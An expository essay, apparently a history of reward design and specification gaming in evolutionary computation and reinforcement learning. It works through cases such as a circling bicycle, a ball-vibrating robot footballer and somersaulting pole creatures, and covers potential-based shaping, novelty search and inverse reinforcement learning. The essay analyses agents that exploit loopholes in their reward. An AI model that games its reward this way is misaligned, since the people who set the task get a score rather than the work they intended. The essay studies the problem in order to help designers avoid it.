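In *Agents*, Holden (2005) at Cambridge changed the example to a robot that cleans cars, and first measured its performance by "maximum removal of dirt in minimum time". He then considered damage to the car and the use of water and energy, which this measure leaves out, and concluded that choosing a performance measure can be tricky. He didn't mention that a robot might muddy the car so that it could clean it again.

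Sheppard, in *Artificial Intelligence*, a set of slides for a 2009 course at Montana State University, lists a performance measure as one of four things a rational agent requires, with no advice on choosing it. He repeats the English tutor and its test score. (There is a slide about cheating, but it concerns the students.)

These slides suggest how a student might have come to see dirt collected as a standard example of a performance measure, when the book used it as an example of a bad one. However, five courses are too few to represent all teaching, and lecturers say things they do not put on slides. Holden and Sheppard also assigned the textbook, so their students could have found the warning there.

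### The fitness function in evolutionary computation textbooks

In evolutionary computation, the performance measure is called the fitness function. David Goldberg's *Genetic Algorithms in Search, Optimization, and Machine Learning* (1989) presents it as an advantage that a genetic algorithm needs no knowledge of the problem beyond a score for each candidate. The same algorithm can therefore work on problems as different as pipelines and aircraft parts.

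Goldberg gives detailed advice on scaling scores. If parents are chosen in proportion to fitness, one exceptional candidate can take over a population within a few generations. He recommends rescaling the scores so that the average stays the same and the best candidate gets a modest multiple of it, such as twice the average. In a population of nine honest cleaners that score 1 and one dumper that scores 48, the average is 5.7, so the dumper would get about 8.4 of the next ten places on average without scaling, and 2 with it. Rescaling gives the search more time to explore, but it doesn't change the order of the scores, so the dumper still ranks first and will probably take over a little later.

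Melanie Mitchell's *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms* (1996) cautions against reading too much into a high score. She describes how Robert Axelrod evolved strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. Axelrod scored every strategy against the same eight opponents. Some evolved strategies did better against them than Tit for Tat, the simple strategy that had won his earlier tournaments. Mitchell warns that this doesn't make them better in general, since a strategy's score depends on its opponents, which never changed.

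She also describes an experiment by Daniel Hillis in which the tests changed too. Hillis evolved sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put a list of numbers in order. He also evolved the test lists, rewarding those that the networks failed to sort. His best network for sixteen numbers went from 65 comparisons to 61, when the best known network used 60. Evolving the tests makes it harder for a network to succeed by suiting a few particular lists. It would not help with a vacuum cleaner rewarded for the dirt it collects, because one that dumps dirt and collects it again scores well on any floor.

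In *Introduction to Evolutionary Computing* (2003), Agoston Eiben and James Smith explain that the fitness function defines what counts as an improvement. They use "performance measure" for how well the algorithm itself is doing. These measures include the proportion of runs that succeed, the average of the best fitness reached, and the number of candidates the algorithm evaluates before finding a solution. All three depend on the fitness function. For example, if success means collecting at least 40 kilograms of dirt in a shift, an algorithm has a success rate of 100 per cent if every run produces a vacuum cleaner that reaches that total by dumping dirt and collecting it again.

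Riccardo Poli, William Langdon and Nicholas McPhee, in *A Field Guide to Genetic Programming* (2008), describe the fitness measure as the main way, and often the only way, to tell the system what a problem requires. They say it might be based on quantities such as error, time, money or the payoff in a game. When the fitness measure is the only way, the designer has to include every requirement in it, even those a human programmer would take for granted, such as that a sorting program must return the numbers it was given.

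## Reward as the statement of the goal, 1998 to 2004

Reinforcement learning researchers went further than Poli and his co-authors and treated the reward as the goal itself. In 2004 Richard Sutton proposed that every goal can be stated as a reward. If he was right, a loophole means the designer chose the wrong reward when a right one existed.

### What to achieve, not how

Six years earlier, Sutton and Andrew Barto had advised designers in their textbook, *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, to use the reward to tell a robot what to achieve, "not how you want it achieved". A chess program, for example, should get a reward for winning, but not for taking the opponent's pieces or controlling the centre of the board. If captures also earned a reward, they warned, the program might find a way to take pieces even at the cost of losing the game.

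Suppose a win earns 1 point, a draw or a loss earns nothing, and each capture earns 0.1. A win with two captures is then worth 1.2 points, and a draw with thirteen captures is worth 1.3. A program that maximizes its score and has found both ways to play will capture the thirteen pieces and draw.

A smaller bonus would solve only part of the problem. At 0.05 points per capture, taking all fifteen of the opponent's capturable pieces would add 0.75, so any win would beat any draw. But a chess player usually has to choose between plans with different chances of winning. A cautious plan with a 70 per cent chance of a win and two captures is worth $0.7+0.1=0.8$. A greedy plan with a 50 per cent chance and eight captures is worth $0.5+0.4=0.9$. The program would choose the greedy plan, lowering its chance of winning by 20 percentage points to capture six more pieces.

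Chess suits this advice unusually well, because its rules define winning and a computer can check them. Sutton and Barto's textbook also mentions that researchers have taught robots to walk by rewarding forward motion at each time step. The reward is proportional to the motion, so it specifies a result and leaves the method open, as they recommend. But it is less secure than the chess reward, because it is close to the score that led Sims's simulation to evolve tall creatures that simply fell over.

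They also describe an office robot that earns a reward for each empty drink can it collects, once the can is confirmed to be empty. Without the check, the robot could take full cans from people's desks. Even with it, the robot could earn more reward by putting an empty can back and collecting it again, like the vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt. In the fuller version of the example, however, the learning program can only choose to search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or go home to recharge, so it cannot choose to put a can back.

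It can be hard to tell whether part of a reward describes what the designer wants or how to achieve it. In another example, a robot arm earns a reward for each object it moves and loses a little for jerky motion. The formula is the same whatever the reason for the penalty. If jerks damage the objects, smoothness is part of the goal. If the designer only believes that good arms move smoothly, the penalty is a hint about method.

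Sutton and Barto point out that a designer can still give a learning program such hints through the starting values of its estimates of how much reward to expect. A guess is safer there than in the reward itself, because the program can correct its estimates from experience, whereas the reward is the standard it learns by.

### Putting the reward out of reach

Sutton and Barto write that newcomers are sometimes surprised that the reward comes from the environment and not from the agent. They place it there because they draw the boundary between the two at the limit of the agent's control. A robot's motors, limbs and battery belong to the environment because the learning program cannot change them at will. The program may have exact information about how the environment calculates the reward, but it must not be able to assign itself a reward.

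This serves the same purpose as Russell and Norvig's rule that an outside authority should judge the agent. It also affects who is to blame for a loophole, because Sutton and Barto define a task as a complete specification of the environment, including the reward. Under this definition, a bicycle-riding program that earns the most reward by going in circles has performed its task perfectly, and a designer who objects must have intended a different task.

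The boundary between agent and environment is a convention, though. A real robot's reward comes from sensors and a computer, and classifying these as part of the environment does not physically prevent the robot's arm from reaching them. Sutton and Barto state what the designer has to ensure, but they do not explain how.

### The reward hypothesis

In 1998 Sutton and Barto were still cautious about how widely the approach applied. They proposed that any problem of learning goal-directed behaviour can be reduced to three signals, for actions, states and rewards. But they conceded that this might not be a useful way to represent every problem, and one of their exercises asks the reader to think of clear exceptions.

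Sutton hypothesised in 2004 that everything "we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of" as maximising "the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal (reward)". Taha gives this date and wording in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, which recounts a 2023 discussion between Sutton and the philosopher Julia Haas.

Michael Littman, another reinforcement learning researcher, often shares the credit for the reward hypothesis. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2021), which Littman co-authored, calls it "Sutton and Littman's reward hypothesis" and dates Sutton's statement of it to 2004 and Littman's to 2017. These dates do not settle who had the idea first.

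Most of the technical words in the hypothesis restrict what a goal can be. A scalar is a single number, so the designer has to put speed, safety and noise on one scale. Rewards are added into a cumulative sum, so a good hour can make up for a bad one. The agent maximises an expected value, so it is indifferent between a certain 10 points and an even chance of 20 or nothing. "Well thought of" is the loosest phrase, since it is unclear what would count as a bad way of thinking of a goal.

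### From the hypothesis to the designer's error

Together with the textbook's division of labour, the hypothesis supports an argument for the designer's-error view:

1. For anything a designer wants, some reward function expresses it.
2. The designer supplies a reward function, and the learning program looks for behaviour that maximises it.
3. When a loophole appears, the program has found behaviour that scores at least as well as the behaviour the designer wanted, so it has worked correctly.
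4. The designer's reward function therefore did not express what the designer wanted.
5. Since another reward function did express it, the designer made a mistake by not choosing that one.

The first line is the hypothesis. The next three follow from the division of labour and the definition of a loophole. Only the last line depends on the hypothesis, and it is the weakest part of the argument. The existence of a suitable reward function does not show that the designer could have found it, so choosing a different one was not necessarily a mistake.

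A suitable reward function exists for any one policy, which is easy to prove. The designer gives the program 1 point whenever it takes the action that the wanted policy would take, and nothing otherwise. The wanted policy then earns the point at every step, and any policy that departs from it earns less. This works for chess, walking or cleaning a floor. But to write the function down, the designer would have to know the right action in every state, and could then program those actions directly. People use reinforcement learning because they can often recognise success without knowing how to achieve it, and this kind of reward function loses that advantage.

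A usable reward function has to be short enough to write and based on things that the simulator or robot can measure. In chess, the designer can copy it from the rules of the game. Walking has no such rules, so the designer has to hope that a formula based on positions, speeds and forces will distinguish walking from other ways of crossing a floor.

Checking a candidate formula is also difficult. A designer can check that it ranks walking above limping, hopping and lying still, but the program will also search movements the designer never imagined. Two formulas that give the same results on every example the designer tries can still differ on the one the program finds, which is the problem the geologists had with semblance.

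Engineers still find it hard to turn what they want into a reward. *Reward Training Wheels* (2025), a robotics paper, describes designing extra rewards by hand as time-consuming and prone to human bias. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a 2023 paper about a humanoid robot, gives two simple ways to turn an engineer's intention into a formula: score the squared distance from the desired state, or give a point for success. Both often lead to unexpected and undesired behaviour.

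The designer's-error view is more convincing as advice about repairs. After Sims saw his towers, he changed the test and got creatures that moved themselves. It would have been strange to make the genetic algorithm worse at finding high scores instead. Later researchers did question the second line of the argument, by giving the agent a different reward from the designer's. But where to make a repair is a separate question from what the designer should have known beforehand. Someone who rewards a chess program for captures has ignored a warning in the standard textbook, whereas Punch's physicists had a well-tested energy model and no such warning about it.

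### Goals that no reward function expresses

The first line of the argument also has problems. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) works out exactly which goals the hypothesis covers, without confirming or refuting it.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) summarises a result by Bowling and his co-authors, who treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible outcomes. A reward function captures the goal if ranking agents by their expected return gives the same order as ranking them by those preferences. Bowling and his co-authors prove that a Markov reward function, in which the reward depends only on the current state and action, can capture the goal if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. Four of these come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice under risk.

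| Axiom | Requirement | A designer who breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two outcomes, one is better or they are equally good | Has no way to compare a gain in justice with a gain in happiness |
| Transitivity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C | Prefers a quiet robot to a fast one, a fast one to a cheap one, and a cheap one to a quiet one |
| Independence | Mixing the same chance of a third outcome into two options does not change which is better | Pays extra for certainty |
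| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Refuses any risk of injury, however small, for a cleaner floor |
| γ-temporal indifference | Putting the same step before two futures multiplies the difference in their value by $\gamma$, whatever the step is | Wants today's choice to match yesterday's |

The last axiom reflects how returns add up. If a step earns $r$ and the return after it is $G$, the total is $r+\gamma G$. The totals for two futures that follow the same step therefore differ by $\gamma(G_1-G_2)$, which does not depend on $r$.

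A perfectly ordinary wish can violate it. Suppose a hotel robot greets two guests in turn, and the manager wants it to use the same language for both, either English or French. Let the rewards for the first greeting be $e_1$ and $f_1$, let those for the second be $e_2$ and $f_2$, and ignore the discount. Two English greetings must score more than English followed by French, so

$$e_1+e_2>e_1+f_2$$

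and $e_2$ must be greater than $f_2$. But two French greetings must score more than French followed by English, so $f_2$ must also be greater than $e_2$. No four numbers will do. The manager can fix this by having the robot record the first greeting as part of its state, because the reward for the second can then depend on it. A designer who did not realise that the state lacked this information could adjust the rewards for a long time without success.

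Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan concentrate on completeness and independence. Their discussion of completeness draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who argues that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass. They suggest that a walk on the beach and a breakfast may likewise have no common measure. Anyone who writes a reward function covering both has to value them on a single scale, even if the person whose goal it describes has no such scale.

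For independence they cite a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Many people would take a certain million over a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of five million, an 89 per cent chance of one million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of the same people would take a 10 per cent chance of five million over an 11 per cent chance of one million. Let $u_1$ and $u_5$ be the values of one and five million, and give nothing a value of zero. The first choice implies

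$$u_1>0.10\,u_5+0.89\,u_1,\quad\text{so}\quad 0.11\,u_1>0.10\,u_5$$

The second choice implies $0.10\,u_5>0.11\,u_1$. No values fit both choices, so an agent that maximises expected value cannot share these preferences. A designer may care about certainty for its own sake, and a reward function of this kind cannot express that, even if one can argue that the choices are irrational and that a designer should not want a robot to copy them.

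Abel and colleagues also cite a proof by Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate that Markov rewards cannot express risk-sensitive goals or goals with several separate criteria. Abel and colleagues recommend only that researchers know what they give up when they write a goal as a reward, and be open to other ways to describe goals. They admit that the reward hypothesis hardly deserves to be called a dogma, since its original purpose was to organise people's thinking about goals.

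Continuity has the most obvious practical consequences. Suppose a cleaning robot gets 1 point for each clean square and loses 1,000 for injuring someone. It will clean one more square if the risk of injury is below one in a thousand. Raising the penalty to a million points lowers the acceptable risk to one in a million, but no finite penalty expresses a refusal to take any risk at all. (Designers who say that they would accept no risk may not mean it, since they also let people drive to work.)

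These objections do not explain most of the loopholes that researchers found. Sims wanted creatures that walked rather than towers that fell over, and that preference violates none of the axioms. A proof that a suitable score existed would not have helped him, because he needed to know which score to use.

### The circling bicycle

Even a reward that expresses the goal exactly can be almost useless for learning. For example, a maze might have 20 junctions, each with one right turn and one wrong one. Escaping earns 1 point, and a single wrong turn ends the attempt. A program that chooses at random will escape about once in a million attempts, and every other attempt earns zero, whether it fails at the first junction or the last.

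Animal trainers get round this problem by rewarding partial progress. Parr's lecture slides *Shaping* (2024) give the example of teaching a dog to fetch slippers. The trainer first rewards the dog for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up, and finally for bringing them back. Reinforcement learning researchers borrowed the idea under the name shaping, although Sutton and Barto warned against giving extra rewards for partial progress in chess.

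In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated bicycle to stay upright and ride to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles. They blamed their reinforcement function and added that circles of a certain size are physically very stable for a bicycle.

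Suppose the goal is a kilometre away, each metre of progress earns 1 point, and the bicycle rides in a circle 60 metres across. On each lap it gets 60 metres closer to the goal and then 60 metres farther away, so it earns 60 points and loses none for moving away. After 17 laps it has 1,020 points. Riding straight to the goal would have earned 1,000 points for progress, and the ride would then be over.

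Parr attributes the circling to an extra reward for balancing, which is not the mistake that Randløv and Alstrøm reported. Such a reward could still cause circling, because if staying upright earns enough, an agent may do better to circle forever than to risk a turn towards the goal.

Alongside the bicycle, Parr describes a robot footballer that was rewarded for reaching the ball. It "vibrated" beside the ball, touching it repeatedly without trying to score. In chess, a small enough bonus for each captured piece at least ensures that a win is worth more than a draw, because there are only fifteen pieces to take. But a robot can touch the ball any number of times. If a goal is worth 1 point and a touch 0.001, a robot that touches the ball ten times a second earns the value of a goal every 100 seconds.

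Ng and colleagues found a form of shaping reward that avoids the problem. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which is higher for states that seem more promising. Moving from $s$ to $s'$ then earns an extra reward of

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

If $\gamma=1$, a loop through $n$ states that ends where it began earns

$$[\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)]+[\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)]+\dots+[\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_n)]=0$$

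Each potential is added once and subtracted once. For the bicycle, the potential could be the negative of its distance to the goal in metres. The bicycle would then gain 60 points on one half of the lap and lose them on the other.

When $\gamma$ is below 1, a single loop may earn a nonzero total from shaping, but shaping still doesn't change which policy is best. Over a ride of $T$ steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$. If the designer sets the potential to zero wherever a ride can end, the first term is zero. If the ride never ends, the first term shrinks towards zero as long as the potentials are bounded. In both cases the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state, so every policy gets the same total from shaping.

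The formula also makes it safe to reward captures in chess. If the potential is 0.1 for each piece taken and zero once the game is over, then with no discounting the program earns 0.1 at every capture and loses the total when the game ends. A draw with thirteen captures is therefore worth 0 and a win is worth 1, but the program still gets an early hint that taking pieces tends to help.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that a shaping reward of any other form can make a worse policy earn the most reward unless the designer knows something more about the environment. Careful weighting alone therefore cannot guarantee that such a reward is safe. Parr also mentions a later observation by Eric Wiewiora that potential-based shaping is equivalent to using the potentials as the program's initial estimates of value. Sutton and Barto had recommended initial estimates as a way to supply prior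 knowledge, so potential-based shaping is a version of their approach.

The guarantee for potential-based shaping covers only mistakes in the shaping. It preserves the best policy under the original reward, even if that policy exploits a loophole. A walker scored by its distance at the moment it falls would still do best as a tall pole, whatever potential the designer chose.

A bicycle can also go in circles when the reward has no error. Martin (2004), in *The Essential Dynamics Algorithm*, reports that a later version of Randløv's program needed 4,200 attempts to reach the goal for the first time. Its finished policies circled and drifted towards the goal, covering about 7 kilometres to travel 1 kilometre. Cook (2004), in *It Takes Two Neurons To Ride a Bicycle*, complains that a reinforcement learner still could not ride in a straight line after 1,700 practice rides.

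Martin tested 100,000 simple policies chosen at random. Of these, 549 reached the goal on all thirty test rides, and more than half of those took a route within 1 per cent of the shortest. Good policies were therefore fairly easy to find, at least among simple ones. If the later reward no longer favoured circling, the long route resulted from a failure of search rather than a loophole in the reward.

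According to Parr's slides, "everybody changed how they do shaping" after the 1999 paper. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports, however, that most successes in robotics have come from ordinary shaping rewards, which lack the guarantee. In its tests on a humanoid robot, potential-based shaping made learning only marginally faster, but it was much less sensitive to the size of the rewards and therefore easier to tune.

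## Attempts to change the objective rather than patch it, 2000 to 2014

Peter Krčah, a computer scientist in Prague, wanted to evolve simulated creatures that jumped. He built on Sims's work but used a different simulator. Lehman and colleagues report that he first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres. Occasionally it produced a tall tower that stood still, because its centre of gravity was already higher than a jumping creature's could get.

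Krčah then changed the score. He took the block that was closest to the ground at the start of the test and measured the greatest height it reached afterwards, so a motionless tower would gain nothing from its height. Some very tall creatures then earned scores nearly ten times as high. When he watched them, he saw a few large blocks, like a head, on top of a long thin pole. The creature somersaulted without jumping, by kicking its foot off the ground and falling head first while the foot swung up into the air.

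The second score is the greatest height reached by the block that was lowest at the start. A pole that ends up upside down scores about its own length, so evolution could still raise the score by making the body taller.

An obvious third attempt would be to score the greatest height reached by the creature's lowest block, $\max_t\min_i h_i(t)$. A tower would score nothing, and so would a pole standing on its head. But a tall creature with light legs and most of its weight two metres up could still score well by snapping its legs up against its body, which would leave every block nearly two metres in the air for an instant without any push off the ground. Whether evolution would find this trick depends on how strong the joints are, and a designer would probably find out by seeing it happen in the simulation.

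Lehman and colleagues do not mention a third score. Krčah was mainly interested in making evolution faster, and *Towards Efficient Evolutionary Design of Autonomous Robots* (Krčah, 2008) proposed a more efficient algorithm for evolving a robot's body and neural network together. Other researchers did study the choice of objective as a problem in its own right, although few started from loopholes.

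### How much of the answer is in the score

In *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics* (2008), Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis surveyed the scores researchers had used to evolve robot controllers, concentrating on work with real robots. They sorted the scores into seven classes by how much the designer had to know about the solution beforehand.

| Class of fitness function | What the designer supplies | Prior knowledge |
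|---|---|---|
| Training data | The right output for each example input | Very high |
| Behavioural | Marks for particular ways of acting | High |
| Functional incremental | A series of scores, from a simple skill up to the whole task | Moderate to high |
| Tailored | Marks for ways of acting and for results | Moderate |
| Environmental incremental | Surroundings that become more difficult | Moderate |
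| Competitive | Contests between robots | Very low to moderate |
| Aggregate | Success or failure at the whole task | Very low |

The main distinction is between scoring what a robot does and scoring what it achieves. A designer who wants a robot to avoid obstacles might reward it for turning when its front sensors detect something nearby. Nelson and colleagues point out that such robots are learning to turn when their front sensors respond, rather than to avoid objects as such. A robot could presumably score well by staying next to a wall and turning on the spot.

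An aggregate score for a robot that collects objects and takes them to a nest would count the objects in the nest at the end of the trial. This leaves the method entirely to evolution, but a random controller is very unlikely to find an object, pick it up, carry it to the nest and put it down, so every robot in the first generation may score zero. Researchers call this the bootstrap problem. Layzell had rewarded his circuits for noise because of this problem.

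Most designers compromised by using behavioural or tailored functions, which were by far the largest group. Nelson and colleagues say that designers arrived at them by trial and error. *Emergent Morphology*, a page on Jeffrey Ventrella's website about evolved animated creatures, gives a typical example. The basic score measured locomotion. To make the movement more realistic, extra terms rewarded a creature for holding its head high and penalised it for moving its head about or hitting it on the ground.

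Nelson and colleagues wanted robots that could learn tasks their designers did not fully understand, so they judged progress by how little the designer had to put in. They would count it as a real advance if robots learned to find a light with much less prior knowledge, but not if they learned it in half the computing time. This ranking did not take loopholes into account, and it does not predict where they will occur. Sims and Krčah used scores that contained little advice about how to move, and both evolved towers. A vacuum cleaner that earns marks for picking up dirt has a behavioural score, near the other end of the table, but it can also exploit its score by dumping the dirt and picking it up again.

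The ranking does explain why patches have a drawback. Krčah could have got rid of his poles by rewarding creatures for bending their legs and pushing off, but specifying how to jump would also have ruled out any good method he had not thought of. Nelson and colleagues suggested using a tailored function only until some robots could do the task badly, then scoring robots only on success or failure and having them compete against one another to keep raising the difficulty. They acknowledged that nobody had yet shown that evolution could produce complex controllers in general. The most complex behaviours in their survey combined three or four simpler ones. Their approach also still requires someone to define success, and Krčah had already defined a successful jump wrongly twice.

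Even a reward that gives a robot only a modest hint can mislead it. Nelson and colleagues note that if a robot is rewarded for getting closer to a light, straight-line distance may be a poor measure among walls and corridors, because the robot may have to move away from the light before it can reach it.

### Rewarding whatever is new

Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, tested novelty search, a method that rewards a candidate for behaving differently from earlier candidates and gives it no credit for approaching the goal.

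The designer first decides how to describe a behaviour and how to measure the distance between two descriptions. The program keeps an archive of behaviours that were unusual when they first appeared. It then scores a new behaviour $x$ by its average distance from its $k$ nearest neighbours in the archive and the current population:

$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{dist}(x,\mu_i)$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the $i$th nearest neighbour. Lehman and Stanley used $k=15$. They described a maze robot's behaviour only by where it finished, so a robot that stops in a crowded corner, on average 2 units from its fifteen nearest neighbours, scores 2, while one that stops in an empty corridor, on average 60 units from its own, scores 60. Once many robots have finished in that corridor, the score for stopping there falls, and selection favours robots that stop elsewhere.

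The robot had six sensors that measured the distance to obstacles and four that indicated the direction of the goal. It had 400 time steps to reach the goal. An algorithm called NEAT evolved its neural network, starting with small networks and gradually adding nodes and connections. Lehman and Stanley ran NEAT with the novelty score, with random scores, and with a conventional fitness function, $300-d$, where $d$ is the robot's final distance from the goal. They used two mazes with dead ends near the goal. In the harder one, a robot had to pass through areas with much lower fitness to reach the goal. They ran each method 40 times per maze, with up to 250,000 evaluations per run.

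| Basis for selection | Medium maze, runs solved | Medium maze, average evaluations | Hard maze, runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 | 18,274 | 39 |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 | 56,334 | 3 |
| Random | 21 | – | 4 |

On the hard maze, selecting the robots that finished closest to the goal was no better than selecting at random. Successful runs of novelty search took 35,109 evaluations on average. Novelty search also found simpler networks on the medium maze, averaging about 25 connections, compared with 67 for the conventional search.

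A better fitness function, based on distance along the corridors, would have led the robots to the goal, but a designer can calculate that distance only by solving the maze first. Nelson and colleagues wanted to avoid that kind of prior knowledge. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, make a similar point about carefully graded sequences of tasks, which can steer a search past dead ends. Somebody has to know which intermediate steps lead to the goal, and for an ambitious goal that may be impossible. They compare the problem to a Chinese finger trap, in which a person has to push their fingers together, which seems to make things worse, before they can get them out.

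In the same work, they evolved controllers for a simulated two-legged walker. A conventional score may reward the walker that falls the farthest, which probably doesn't lead to walking. Novelty search rewards walkers for falling in new ways, and when those run out, a walker has to stay up longer to do something new. The controllers produced by novelty search walked significantly farther than those from a search that rewarded distance.

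Lehman and Stanley blamed the objective more directly than most of their colleagues did, writing that the word "deception" reflects "a fault in the objective function". But this fault differs from a loophole, which lets unintended behavior outscore the intended behavior, as when Krčah's somersaulting poles outscored his jumpers. In the maze, a robot at the goal still scores higher (about 300) than a robot in a dead end 20 units from the goal (280), but the conventional search gets stuck before reaching the goal.

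Novelty search still requires researchers to specify what they want. Lehman and Stanley counted a maze as solved when a robot finished within five units of the goal, and they say the program must check every candidate against such a criterion to know when to stop. The objective no longer guides the search, but it still determines which result to keep. If Krčah had used novelty search and kept the creature whose lowest block rose highest, he could still have ended up with a creature shaped like a pole.

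The result also depends on how the designer describes behaviour. Final position suits a maze because the whole task is to reach a place, but it would be a bad choice for an open floor with a faulty simulator. The hypothetical walker that sinks through the floor and drifts for 120 metres would finish where no correctly simulated walker ever had, so novelty search would give it a very high score. A designer might find the bug sooner that way, but would still have to fix it. Lehman and Stanley do not claim that novelty search is easier to set up than an ordinary search, and they note that it does not tend to improve a solution once it has found one. They suggest passing its best results to a conventional search for refinement, which brings back the objective and any loophole in it.

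### Working backwards from behaviour to reward

In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* proposed a way to obtain a reward function without writing one. The method starts with behaviour, assumes that it is optimal, and works out what reward it could be optimal for, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the best behaviour under a given reward.

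A reward can explain an observed behaviour only if the action taken in each state is worth at least as much as every alternative. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives Ng and Russell's condition from this requirement. A house with two rooms is enough to illustrate it. Suppose a person can stay put or change rooms at each step, and that they always go to room B and remain there. Let the rewards for being in the two rooms be $r_A$ and $r_B$, with discount factor $\gamma$. The values of the rooms are then

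$$V_B=\frac{r_B}{1-\gamma},\qquad V_A=r_A+\gamma V_B$$

Choosing room B is optimal if $V_B\geq V_A$. Subtracting the second equation from $V_B$ gives $V_B-V_A=(1-\gamma)V_B-r_A=r_B-r_A$. So the behaviour is optimal for every reward with $r_B\geq r_A$.

Rewards of 0 for room A and 1 for room B satisfy this condition, but so do 100 and 101, and so do 0 and 0. With zero reward everywhere, all behaviour is equally good, so this reward is consistent with anything a person might do. The observations narrow down the possible rewards but don't determine a single one. *Lecture 23 Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains that researchers add a second objective to choose among them, and that this objective varies between studies. A common choice is the reward that makes the observed behaviour better than the alternatives by the widest margin. This preference is sensible, but the behaviour doesn't show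 whether the chosen reward is the one the person had in mind.

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a program can sometimes perform almost as well as an expert, judged by the expert's own reward, without identifying that reward. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights $w$. For driving, the features might include speed and distance from other cars. Let $\mu_E$ be the expert's expected discounted total for each feature and $\mu$ the learner's. The learner's expected return then differs from the expert's by $w\cdot(\mu-\mu_E)$. If $w$ has length at most 1 and $\mu$ is within a distance $\varepsilon$ of $\mu_E$, the returns differ by at most $\varepsilon$, whatever the weights are.

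Ng and Russell gave two uses for their method, learning a skill from a demonstration and discovering what reward a natural system is optimising, neither of which concerns loopholes. Abbeel and Ng came closer by recommending their approach for tasks such as driving, where people find it difficult to write down how much each consideration should count. That is a specification problem, but they were worried about getting the balance right, not about a learner finding an absurd way to score.

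The method can still rule out some loopholes. Suppose a person cleaning a floor could tip the dirt out and collect it again, but never does. If their reward were the amount of dirt collected, their behaviour would not be optimal, because repeating the collection would increase their reward. The program can therefore reject that reward even if nobody has thought of the trick. This is an advantage over Krčah's method, in which each correction followed a failure.

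Learning the objective from demonstrations rules out only tricks that the demonstrator could have used but didn't. A person who walks across a room provides no evidence about whether growing thirty-metre legs is acceptable, because they could not have grown them. Abbeel and Ng's version can also fail when its list of features omits something important. If the list for a cleaning robot includes clean squares and time but not scratches on the furniture, the robot can match the expert's totals exactly and still ruin the table, because the program doesn't record the care that the expert visibly took to avoid scratching it.

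Inverse reinforcement learning also needs somebody who can do the task well. Sims could not demonstrate how a creature made of blocks should walk, since he was running the program partly to find out. If the demonstrator makes mistakes, a program that assumes optimal behaviour will treat them as things the demonstrator wanted.

### One reward for the designer, another for the agent

Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, notes that conventional reinforcement learning is "not concerned with processes that generate reward signals". He considers this an advantage, because it lets people apply the same theory to many different problems. But it also gave designers little guidance on where rewards should come from, so they normally used whatever they wanted to maximise as the agent's reward.

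In 2009 Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Barto questioned that step with a comparison to evolution. Natural selection depends on reproductive success, but an animal learns from rewards such as the taste of food. The rewards that would make an animal most successful in its surroundings need not be measures of reproductive success.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (2010), applied the same idea to a designer and a program. The designer has an objective reward, $R_O$, which records what the designer wants. The agent learns or plans with its own reward function, $R(\cdot\,;\theta)$, whose shape depends on adjustable numbers $\theta$. The designer's average return is

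$$U(\theta)=\lim_{N\to\infty}E\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=0}^{N}R_O(s_t)\ \middle|\ R(\cdot\,;\theta)\right]$$

The optimal reward problem is to find the $\theta$ that maximizes $U$. The agent acts on $R$, but the designer judges the outcome by $R_O$. If the agent could plan perfectly, setting $R$ equal to $R_O$ would be hard to beat, so the interesting cases are those in which the agent plans imperfectly.

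One of the experiments put a simulated bird in a grid of nine squares, arranged as three dead-end corridors that joined at one side. There was always one worm, at the far end of a corridor. When the bird ate it, another appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The designer's reward was 1 for each worm eaten and 0 otherwise.

After a meal, the bird has to take two steps out of its corridor, at least one step across and two steps into another corridor before it can eat again. Counting the eating itself, the next reward is at least six actions away. A planner of depth 4, in Sorg and colleagues' numbering, considers only five actions, so every plan it can make from that position is worth zero, and leaving the empty corridor scores no better than staying. A reward for heading towards the exit would make leaving score higher, even though reaching the exit is not part of the designer's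 goal.

Sorg and colleagues let the agent's reward adjust while the bird foraged, starting from the designer's own reward. The agent plans with its current reward, acts, and records whether the designer's reward arrived. It then estimates how a small change in $\theta$ would alter its choices, and how those choices would alter the designer's return. Multiplying the two effects gives a direction in which to change $\theta$. In the plotted results, the bird with planning depth 4 eventually ate more worms than an identical bird whose reward stayed fixed. At depth 6, enough to see the next worm wherever it appears, adjusting the reward made no visible difference.

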